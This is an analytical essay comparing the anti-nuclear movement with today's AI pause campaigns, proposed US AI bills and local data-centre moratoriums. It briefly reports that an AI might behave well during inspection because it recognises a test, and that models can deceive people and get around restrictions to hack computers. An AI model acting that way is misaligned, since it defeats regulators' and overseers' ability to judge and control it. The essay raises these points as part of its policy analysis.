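Suppose a new reactor would replace a coal plant and prevent 200 deaths a year, but would have a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 4,000 people. Accidents would kill four people a year on average. A regulator who approved the reactor would be severely blamed after an accident, while one who refused it would face almost no blame, because nobody could tell which deaths the reactor would have prevented.

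Korzekwa thinks this imbalance helps explain how regulators can hold back technologies worth billions of dollars. He is unsure whether anyone designed it that way. It may come from politics, where blaming an official wins more support than praising one. Jack Devanney makes the same complaint about American nuclear regulators.

In his summary of the 2023 debate, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that regulation fails in a predictable direction, usually preventing bad things but preventing good things too. His example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By his account, the United States had no major nuclear accident after the commission began work in 1975 because the commission prevented anyone from building a plant until 2023.

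Both halves of that example are wrong. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, four years after the commission took over, and utilities opened dozens of reactors while it was in charge. The commission also licensed Shoreham over local opposition and changed its evacuation planning rules in a way that helped Seabrook open. It was often slow and demanding, but it was not trying to stop nuclear power altogether.

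Alexander didn't use the example to argue against regulating AI. He wrote that a regulator that nearly stopped progress would be depressing if the worst AI could do was send more spam. But people who think AI could destroy the world might reasonably accept that much obstruction, and for them the bias that made nuclear regulation expensive could be a reason to regulate AI.

Alexander's argument depends on regulators being able to recognise a dangerous system. Inspectors can check whether a reactor's pipes are strong enough, but an AI might behave well during an inspection because it could tell it was being tested. He therefore noted that a total stop might be safer than regulation if AI could deceive its inspectors. A cautious regulator could delay many harmless systems and still approve a dangerous one.

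Korzekwa expects people to judge AI decisions with the same bias, but doesn't know whether AI regulators would have the same incentives. Competition with other countries might make their incentives quite different. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An official who delayed an American model could be blamed if China then moved ahead. American nuclear regulators rarely had to worry about such blame, since another country's reactors did not threaten the United States.

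### How technology advocates use the example

Technology investors and entrepreneurs often argue more simply that exaggerated fear stopped nuclear power and will stop AI if people let it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, compares the two in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He writes that exaggerated safety concerns held back nuclear power, causing millions of premature deaths from air pollution and a massive increase in carbon dioxide emissions.

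Ng blames this on oil companies, which he says worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy. He gives no evidence, and the companies' influence is at best a small part of the explanation. Robert Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield, helped pay for the founding of Friends of the Earth. But other oil companies had invested in nuclear power. Gulf Oil owned a reactor manufacturer, and Exxon made reactor fuel. Oil money also doesn't explain why wine growers occupied the site at Wyhl, or why American utilities stopped needing new plants.

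His figure of millions of deaths is possible, but it depends on the generous assumption that the nuclear boom of the 1960s and 1970s would have continued for decades. The reactors that American utilities abandoned half-built would have prevented far fewer deaths, and protest caused only some of those cancellations.

Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to groups that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. He cites a large study by a British group, in which warnings about extinction mostly failed, while warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental harm worked better. If campaigners choose their arguments this way, he expects them to promote rules that don't address any real danger. Anton Leicht similarly worries that a broad coalition will drop existential risk, though he is concerned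 about the effect on AI safety rather than, like Ng, on AI development.

To limit the damage, Ng supports a March 2026 White House proposal to stop states from passing their own laws against AI development, because he fears that a single state could hold back AI across the country. Nuclear history suggests that such a law might not be enough. Federal law put the federal government in charge of reactors' radiation safety, but the Supreme Court let California block new reactors on economic grounds. The White House proposal would leave states in control of zoning, which they could use against data centres in much the same way.

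The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further than Ng. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He also compares slowing AI to murder, because AI could have saved lives.

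Andreessen gets the history of the precautionary principle wrong. Historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, particularly air pollution laws, rather than to opposition to nuclear power. German nuclear opponents later used similar ideas in court. But the principle could also have supported building reactors, since coal smoke was known to kill people.

Ng and Andreessen would both profit from fewer limits on AI. Ng runs a company that teaches people to use AI and a fund that starts AI businesses, and he sits on Amazon's board. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested heavily in AI companies. Their interests don't make them wrong, and Barnett and Manheim reach some of the same conclusions about nuclear power. But Ng and Andreessen say much less than Barnett and Manheim about the possibility that AI is far more dangerous than a reactor.

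### Can a pause coalition keep its demands narrow?

PauseAI has several safeguards against the drift its critics fear. It asks for a halt to only the most capable systems, would give up the pause for a better way to prevent catastrophe, and distances itself from general hostility to AI. It also withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, which shows that it will act against allies.

These safeguards cover what PauseAI does, but other people would write and enforce the law. California's lasting halt on new reactors came from the legislators' compromise, not the campaigners' proposition. Barnett similarly argues that even if AI safety advocates insist on a temporary pause, groups with other reasons for wanting one may succeed in extending it.

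The condition for ending a pause would probably do more than any other wording to keep it short. Nuclear halts lasted for very different lengths of time, depending on what had to happen before they could end.

| Halt | What would end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Most full US reactor licences, from 1971 | The Atomic Energy Commission rewrites its environmental rules | About a year and a half |
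| Construction licences in West Germany, from 1977 | Realistic plans for dealing with waste | Five years |
| New reactors in California, from 1976 | A proven, federally approved way to dispose of waste permanently | 50 years so far |

The American halt was short because the commission could end it by completing its own paperwork. Californians had to wait for the federal government to solve a problem that it still hasn't solved. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and the German and American governments also wanted more reactors, which gave them a reason to hurry.

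Current AI proposals have end conditions of both kinds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. That is fairly similar to the American halt of 1971, although the government would first have to set up the department. The moratorium in Sanders's data centre bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would instead last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI, which could take a very long time. WeMove Europe's request for proof of safety looks most like California's condition, because nobody knows how to provide the proof.

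### What the American bills would stop

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might be short, but the act also contains a permanent ban that could cover far more than the bill's name suggests. The sponsors' first summary defined superintelligence to include systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks. News reports on the version introduced on 23 September describe a narrower definition. According to Cappelletti, it covers only systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

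But that version also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Existing chatbots can already deceive people, so the deception criterion alone, read literally, might cover most of the industry.

Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own description of today's models, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six precursor traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When they announced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can already automate research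 to build smarter AI. They also said that the models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list.

Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but this objection rests on the bill's wording and the sponsors' statements. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. Both are possible if the government interprets the list of traits narrowly. Sanders and Casar also planned for the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies might keep some models if they could remove the banned traits, though nobody can yet do this reliably.

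The penalties would make companies cautious about anything near the limit. People could go to prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. The ban could also prohibit the research that Ngo wanted to protect. Studying why models deceive people requires a model that deceives people, so the law would need a clear exception for that work.

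Some people who worry about superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs even better AI. This would be narrower than a ban on six traits, but it could still affect current work. The evaluation group METR estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving on some tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Congress would have to decide how much of this help to allow, and the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it.

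The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

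| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it could stop | Superintelligence, systems with any precursor trait and, for a time, advanced AI development | Models that the regulator finds dangerous, and growth in capabilities above a set pace |
| When the limits would apply | Permanently for superintelligence, and until safety rules exist for other advanced AI | When the regulator imposes them, with most of the act's measures starting after 18 months |
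| Who would enforce it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A regulator in the Commerce Department |

The SAFE AI Act would be much easier to keep narrow, because a regulator could block one model and let the others continue. But it could grow into Barnett's third kind of pause, in which AI stays legal and the rules gradually become too strict for anyone to meet. Developers would then have to persuade a regulator to loosen its rules, because there would be no pause to wait out and no vote in Congress to win. The American nuclear industry took about half a century to do this with its own regulator.

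The choice of department might have the opposite effect. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, so an AI regulator there could face the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission. Sanders and Casar would avoid this by creating a separate department. But its officials would get little credit for useful AI that they allowed and take the blame for any disaster.

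## Did the movement stop the wrong nuclear technology?

Many people who protested against reactors in the 1970s and 1980s also protested against nuclear weapons. Utilities gave up most of the reactors they had planned, but the nuclear powers kept their bombs. Some critics of pause campaigns expect a similar outcome for AI, in which protesters stop companies that sell useful products but fail to stop military programmes.

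In a 2025 online discussion of why people who care about AI safety don't endorse PauseAI, one participant argued that a universal, effective ban on nuclear weapons would be great, but that any specific ban would probably shift the balance of power without getting rid of the weapons. The participant concluded that the anti-nuclear movement had done a lot of harm "because the things that could be stopped were the good ones".

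Another participant replied that the world has about a sixth as many nuclear weapons as it had in 1986. This participant thought campaigners may have done more good than harm if they contributed to the reduction, but guessed that the collapse of the Soviet Union mattered more. The critic doubted that the campaigners' contribution was large enough to offset the global warming caused by having fewer reactors.

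Both treated the campaigns against nuclear weapons and against nuclear power plants as one movement. If people could easily support one without the other, the reduction in warheads doesn't justify the loss of useful reactors.

### One movement or two?

Early opponents of nuclear weapons often supported nuclear power. In April 1957, eighteen leading West German physicists declared that they would not work on nuclear weapons, and in the same statement called for the peaceful use of atomic energy by every possible means.

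The campaigns against nuclear power and nuclear weapons drew together in the late 1970s. Mobilization for Survival, an American coalition, proposed a three-year moratorium on both, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. After the accident at Three Mile Island and a 1980 leak at the Indian Point plant near New York, environmentalists and peace activists saw that they could work together, according to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*. They feared radiation from both reactors and weapons, and they had often distrusted the same officials. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, had made the country's warheads and overseen its reactors.

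In the early 1980s many of these activists turned to campaigning against nuclear weapons. Helen Caldicott, a paediatrician who had campaigned against reactors, helped revive Physicians for Social Responsibility to warn about nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Friends of the Earth backed the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

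Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, drafted the nuclear freeze proposal in 1979 and 1980. It did not mention reactors, and its organisers worked hard to appeal to the political mainstream. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that they turned down offers of office space on the East Coast and set up their headquarters in St. Louis. The freeze won the support of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, which favoured nuclear power. People could oppose the bomb without opposing reactors, so the two campaigns should be judged separately.

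### What the weapons campaigns won

David Meyer, a sociologist who studies protest, calls the results "modest wins" that took extraordinary effort. In *How to Save the World*, he warns that activists' influence is easy to overlook because they almost always demand more than they get. The table compares four American or international campaigns.

| Campaign | Main demand | What governments did | What continued |
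|---|---|---|---|
| Against nuclear tests, 1950s to 1963 | Stop testing | Banned tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Against missile defence, late 1960s to 1972 | Don't build it | Strictly limited it by treaty | The build-up of missiles for attack |
| Nuclear freeze, early 1980s | Halt the arms race on both sides | Softened their language and resumed talks | Testing, production and deployment |
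| Against the MX missile, 1980s | Don't build it | Built 50 missiles instead of 200 | Other new missiles |

The test ban came after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout, which had turned up in milk and in children's teeth. *Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024) credits scientists and other campaigners with drawing attention to the danger. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty in 1963. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to catch cheating.

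Meyer points out that the number of tests rose after the treaty. Governments had stopped the tests that poisoned the public with fallout, but their weapons designers continued testing underground. Reducing fallout was still a real benefit, but the treaty and the Vietnam War weakened the campaign. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the open air until 1980.

The freeze campaign was far more popular than the campaigns against reactors. In 1982 voters in nine of ten states approved it, and polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent. But this popularity achieved little directly. No weapons programme stopped because Californians voted for the freeze, whereas the state's 1976 law on nuclear waste still keeps out new reactors.

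The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was non-binding and full of qualifications, and the Senate defeated a similar one. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election in 1984. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

Opponents of the MX missile had more success with a narrower goal. The air force wanted to move 200 of these missiles among thousands of shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, so that Soviet planners wouldn't know where to aim. Ranchers and the Mormon church objected, and Reagan dropped the plan in 1981. In December 1982 Congress refused to pay for immediate production. The vote only delayed the money, but no modern president had lost one on an important weapon before, according to *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983). *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright,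 2022) credits a five-year lobbying campaign with helping to cut the number of missiles to 50.

### Who deserves credit for the cuts in warheads?

Historians disagree about how much the weapons campaigns contributed to the treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns, gives them the most credit. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises his view that public opinion was "the critical factor" in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. A University of Notre Dame article (2025) similarly argues that progress on arms limits has usually resulted from protest and organised advocacy. But no mass movement preceded New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons.

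The freeze campaign worried the White House. In April 1982, shortly after two senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Maar found memos in which Reagan's staff discussed how to weaken the campaign. One aide, James Cicconi, wanted the administration to adopt the language of the freeze to win over some of the campaign's supporters. These memos are good evidence that protest changed what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that it changed his policies, because his staff aimed to make the existing policies easier to defend.

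Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's book *Dreams for a Decade*, argues that Freeman exaggerates the activists' influence. Reagan proposed to eliminate a whole class of medium-range missiles on both sides rather than freeze them. He then ignored the protesters and stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe. On this account, the deployment that protesters had tried to prevent got Reagan the 1987 treaty, under which he traded the new missiles for the removal of their Soviet counterparts.

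But the protests had also influenced Reagan's proposal. He later wrote that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where opposition to the new missiles was growing. According to an account quoted by the History News Network, some of the proposal's designers expected the Soviet Union to reject it, which would have made the missiles easier to deploy.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, eventually accepted it. He often met Western peace campaigners and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He also had reasons to flatter them, because he wanted the goodwill of the Western public and the arms race was a burden on the Soviet economy. President George H. W. Bush credited American strength instead. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied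 that the American build-up had intimidated them.

The timing suggests that change in the Soviet Union mattered more than protest. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing through the largest demonstrations and peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that most of the reduction came in the 1990s. By then the freeze campaign had faded and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

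Some of the deepest cuts were made without a treaty. In the last months of the Soviet Union, Bush and the Soviet government each announced that they would withdraw short-range nuclear weapons. The Foreign Policy Association puts the reduction in these weapons at roughly 90 percent. START I, a treaty to cut long-range weapons, was signed in 1991 but took effect only in December 1994, when Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet warheads, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

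The campaigns may have made it easier for Gorbachev to reform and for Reagan to respond. But people had been campaigning against nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and the total number of weapons fell substantially only after the Soviet leadership changed.

### The stockpile today

The nine nuclear powers had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, 83 percent fewer than in 1986. Russia had 5,420, the United States 5,042 and China 620. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads.

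The number of nuclear warheads available for use is rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate it at 9,745, about 130 more than a year earlier. In 2025 it grew for the ninth year in a row, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it.

The number of warheads doesn't show whether the campaigns did more good than harm, because even a tiny reduction in the risk of nuclear war could matter a great deal. If such a war would kill a billion people, and the weapons campaigns reduced the chance of one by just 1 in 70,000, they saved about 14,000 lives on average. The anti-nuclear movement caused about as many deaths if it was responsible for a tenth of those linked to America's half-built reactors. But nobody can measure so small a change in risk, or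 even be sure that the campaigns reduced the risk, since some strategists think that large arsenals deter war.

### Do movements stop whatever is easiest to stop?

The critic's remark suggests more generally that a movement has the most power over civilian, local and lawful activity and the least over secret or military work in rival states. Meyer's account of American politics supports this. State and local officials have no direct control over nuclear weapons policy, and judges and even members of Congress usually have only indirect influence. But a reactor's owner might need the cooperation of a federal regulator, a state commission, several courts and the county police.

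Protesters had even less power over Soviet weapons. When a small group of independent peace activists formed in Moscow in 1982, the authorities put its founder in a psychiatric hospital.

Still, protesters have sometimes stopped military projects. The MX plan was vulnerable because it needed money from Congress and a huge area of land. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, partly because many members of the governing party opposed it. In 1989 crowds in Kazakhstan began demanding the closure of Semipalatinsk, one of the Soviet Union's main nuclear test sites, and Kazakhstan's president closed it in 1991. The tests there were secret military work by a rival of the United States.

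A reader of Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* suggested that political openness explains cases like these. Sweden's democratic government could be expected to listen, and Kazakhstan was unusually free in the last Soviet years. A lack of openness also helps explain why French protesters rarely stopped reactors, even though reactors were civilian and lawful. Access to someone with the power to stop a project seems to matter most. Military programmes usually give protesters less of it, so the argument holds as a tendency, with important exceptions.

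Campaigners helped to end most open-air nuclear bomb testing, which was harmful, so it is also too strong to say that they could stop only good things.

### What this means for an AI pause

If one country banned frontier AI, its government could easily find the companies to shut down, but its own armed forces and developers abroad might carry on. Another participant in the 2025 discussion predicted that military AI would overtake the frozen private sector in about three years. After that, a further pause would need a treaty against secret military research, which this participant thought impossible. The three-year figure is a guess, but the government could certainly hire researchers from the companies it closed.

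The nuclear comparison is misleading in one way. Governments made most of their warheads with material from separate military facilities, so closing a power plant did not take away any bombs. In AI, private companies build the most capable systems, and pause advocates think those systems are the main danger, so the easiest target is also the one they most want to stop. If the prediction is right, a ban in one country would delay the most dangerous work there by up to three years. Whether the delay helped would depend on what researchers learned and how far foreign developers got in the meantime.

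In response, PauseAI rejects a pause by one country alone. *Alistair's Shortform* similarly distinguishes between one well-meaning government pausing while worse ones continue and a global movement pressing many governments for a moratorium at once. A treaty could cover the few countries with the largest developers, including their armed forces. If inspectors could detect violations, it would reach work that a local court or county government never could.

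Much like proposals for a joint AI pause, Forsberg's nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop together so that neither would fall behind. Those two governments owned nearly all the world's warheads, and more than 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze, but the campaign never secured an agreement. AI campaigners would have to persuade at least the United States and China, and Chinese citizens have few ways to put pressure on their government.

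A treaty can also attract many countries but not the ones that have the technology it restricts. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to The Montreal Review's *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good*. No nuclear power took part in the vote or has joined since. An AI treaty would be just as ineffective without the countries that train frontier models.

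The test ban of 1963 shows that a few rivals can agree on a treaty, but they may choose the limits they find easiest to accept. The ban reduced the harm people could see while letting weapons testing continue underground. Governments might similarly limit the AI systems that companies release to the public while allowing more powerful ones to be trained in private. That would reduce visible harm but let the most dangerous development continue.

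## Are today's campaigns against AI and data centres repeating the anti-nuclear pattern?

The American campaign against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, resembles the anti-nuclear movement. It grew out of local fights, includes some of the same national organisations, and relies on permits that local and state officials control. But it has spread much faster, and so far has held up only a small share of construction. Most of its supporters have grievances that a company could settle without slowing AI, which makes them uncertain allies for people who want an AI pause.

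### Hundreds of local pauses

American communities passed 8 data centre moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026, according to Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026). By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

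Other counts are much lower. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, publishes a tracker that listed 55 active moratoriums in April and 183 in August. Some of the difference arises because the tracker drops moratoriums that have expired. But 173 passed in June alone, so it probably missed many. In all the counts, most of the growth came in 2026.

Voters have been even more one-sided than councils. By 4 November they had decided 47 local measures on data centres and chosen tighter controls in 46, according to figures from the American election tracker Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). These votes exaggerate national opposition to data centres, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people are already arguing about them.

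A Gallup poll is better evidence. Teirstein and Yoder (2026) report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that the poll found 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, including 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. But the question was about local construction, and someone can oppose a data centre nearby and still use AI every day.

Politicians in both parties have responded. In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data centre project waiting to connect to the state's grid, according to Fortune (2026). In November, Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or rein in data centres, as Khanna (2026) notes in *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. Six days after the election, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium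 until June 2027 because officials wanted more time to work out regulations. The extension is a very small example of what Matthew Barnett warned about, a temporary pause that grows.

### What New York has paused

New York has the first statewide moratorium, but it covers less than the name suggests. The legislature passed a broader bill on 4 June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, left it unsigned and issued an executive order on 14 July instead. The table relies mainly on two law firms' summaries, Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

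| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 14 July | Passed by the legislature, not signed |
| Smallest data centre covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| What it pauses | Discretionary permits from the state's environmental department | State permits for new data centres |
| How long it lasts | Until the state finishes an environmental study | One year |

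A discretionary permit is one that officials may refuse. Routine permits, which they must grant to anyone who meets the requirements, are still available. The order also does not affect local permits, so a large project can go ahead if it needs no discretionary permit from the environmental department. Applications that the department had judged complete by 14 July are exempt, as are sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

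News reports gave the order a time limit it doesn't have. Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, called it a one-year pause, and ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) said it would last up to a year. But the order sets no deadline for the environmental study, and Davis Polk tells clients that their applications are on hold "for an indefinite period".

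Still, the condition for ending this pause is fairly easy to meet. State officials can finish the study themselves, whereas ending California's halt on new reactors requires a federal solution for nuclear waste. A court could also end the pause sooner, since lawyers are unsure whether a governor may suspend permits this way.

The order also requires officials to consider making data centres pay up front for grid improvements and join an insurance pool afterwards. The pool would cover equipment that a utility built for a data centre and no longer needs. Long Island's electricity customers had no such protection when they paid for Shoreham.

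*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the broader bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December, when its supporters rallied. The law firm Hodgson Russ expected her to veto it by the end of the year because she had already issued the order. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that governors and lawmakers elsewhere were hesitant to copy New York in August. The November elections may have changed that.

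### Members, grievances and methods

Local residents often began opposing data centres before national groups did, as residents had with nuclear plants in the 1960s. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), a sympathetic account, quotes Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which protects forests in the American South. He says that many organisations were caught "flat-footed" and communities had to do the first organising themselves.

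Experienced activists then joined, much as peace campaigners had brought their methods to the fight against reactors. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labour and social justice groups, dissolved at the end of 2025. According to *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026), Saul Levin, the network's director of campaigns, began campaigning against data centres and runs a group chat for their opponents.

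Complaints about data centres most resemble those of Ralph Nader and others who attacked the price of nuclear power. Voters blame data centres for higher electricity bills, strained water supplies and pollution, and object to generous deals that companies made with local officials without consulting the public. They also complain that data centres create few jobs. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an Indiana utility's finding that data centres create about a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries.

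Nothing in this list corresponds to a reactor accident. A data centre cannot contaminate the surrounding county for decades, and people who fear a catastrophe from AI fear the models, wherever they run. The anti-nuclear movement could combine objections to danger and cost in one demand, because closing a plant removed both. Opponents of a data centre, however, can get everything they want if it is built 100 miles away.

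Their methods are also simpler. Local governments make most land-use decisions, so opponents can ask a council for a moratorium instead of occupying a site. In Seattle, climate activists and democratic socialists held panel discussions in autumn 2025, before anyone had publicly announced a large data centre there. In April 2026 the public learned of plans for at least five, and by June Seattle was the largest American city with a moratorium. Opponents of the reactor at Wyhl protested for four years before occupying the site.

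These quick victories cost developers less than the anti-nuclear movement's slow ones cost utilities. A data centre moratorium usually stops new applications, so it blocks a project when the company has spent relatively little, rather than after it has borrowed billions. Edmond's moratorium, for example, bars the city from accepting applications for rezoning and building permits.

### Organisations with a hand in both

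The clearest link between the two movements is Public Citizen, the consumer group that Nader founded in 1971. His anti-nuclear project, Critical Mass, became part of it. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

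This is closer to an AI pause than anything in the data centre campaign, but it is unlikely to succeed in court. Opponents of reactors could show that an agency had broken a particular rule, as they did over Calvert Cliffs, or ask a judge to suspend a permit. Frontier AI has no comparable permit, so the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. They have to persuade a judge that developing the models is itself unlawful. Even a temporary order, though, would affect frontier AI far more directly than a town's building moratorium.

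Food & Water Watch connects more of the groups, with ties to the movement against reactors, the campaign against data centres and part of the pause coalition. Former Public Citizen staff founded it in 2005 under Wenonah Hauter, who had run Public Citizen's energy programme, the successor to Critical Mass. It opposes nuclear power, backed New York's moratorium bill and was a partner in Irreplaceable's national walkout in October.

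Among other national groups, opposition to nuclear power and opposition to data centres overlap less consistently. Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth, which have long opposed nuclear power, were among some 200 environmental groups that signed a letter asking for a halt to new data centres. The Sierra Club, which also opposes nuclear power, did not sign. The AI Now Institute lists reopened nuclear plants among the harms of data centres, along with new gas plants and coal plants that stay open.

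Power the Future, an advocacy group that supports fossil fuels, goes further and claims that national environmental groups run the whole campaign while posing as local residents. The links above show that such groups are involved, and in Seattle activists organised before there was a project to oppose. But national groups couldn't have won 46 of 47 local votes unless many residents agreed with them, and they have little influence over the Republicans who told Gallup they didn't want a data centre nearby.

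### Fear, or voters defending their interests?

James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth, argues in *The axis of US decline*, an essay in his newsletter Faster, Please!, that the old movement has found new targets and the same activists now oppose AI, data centres and nuclear power at once. He suspects that some of them see data centres as a new way to attack the revival of nuclear power, because technology companies want reactors to run their computers. He asks readers to imagine an America that had built the thousand reactors officials planned in the 1960s.

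Two opinion articles make the comparison more bluntly. *The Anti-Nuclear Playbook Comes for Data Centers* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a website that disputes mainstream climate science, argues that raw emotion drove the campaign against reactors and that the campaign against data centres follows the same "fear-driven playbook". The Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* compares the data centre campaign to the Clamshell Alliance's attempt to stop the Seabrook nuclear plant. Seabrook opened anyway and now meets nearly 8 percent of New England's electricity needs.

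Supporters of the campaign say a broad public is protecting itself. Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch calls it a fight between David and Goliath and says the concerns apply to everyone, because nobody wants to pay far more for electricity or run short of water. The polls and ballots are evidence that the opposition is broad, but not of whether the complaints are accurate. Pethokoukis calls worries about electricity and water mostly unfounded but gives no evidence.

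The critics' comparison is weakest on the harm caused by blocking a project. Stopping a reactor often meant burning more coal, whereas stopping a data centre reduces electricity demand, at least locally, and may let a coal plant close. Any loss to society comes from missing out on what the data centre's AI would have produced, such as medical research or useful software, and nobody has measured that loss.

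Pethokoukis has a better argument about nuclear power itself. He cites a JPMorgan estimate that data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use 12 percent by 2028. With fewer data centres, companies designing small reactors would have fewer customers, though most of that loss would come in the 2030s.

Fear and local interests can explain the same opposition. The growers at Wyhl worried about both radiation and their vines. New York may show how much each matters in the new campaign. If opposition fades once data centres pay for their own grid connections and clean power, cost was the main complaint. If it continues, people probably object to AI or to the companies themselves.

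### How much construction has the campaign stopped?

The moratoriums have held up very little construction so far. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, checked individual projects in places with moratoriums. It expected delays to only three projects, which account for 2.3 of the about 21 gigawatts planned there, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the moratoriums didn't apply to the project's site, came after the project had its permits, or would expire before it needed them.

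The United States will probably add about 38 gigawatts in 2027, so the delayed projects equal roughly 6 percent of one year's construction. That figure excludes a permit pause by Texas's environmental regulator, which could have a much larger effect than all the local moratoriums combined.

Companies have already started building most of the data-centre capacity due in 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimates that about three quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 leading states is under construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage, on about 40 large sites. All five authors write for SemiAnalysis, which sells its data to the industry and its investors. But construction already under way is hard to fabricate, so these figures are more trustworthy than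 the firm's forecasts for later years.

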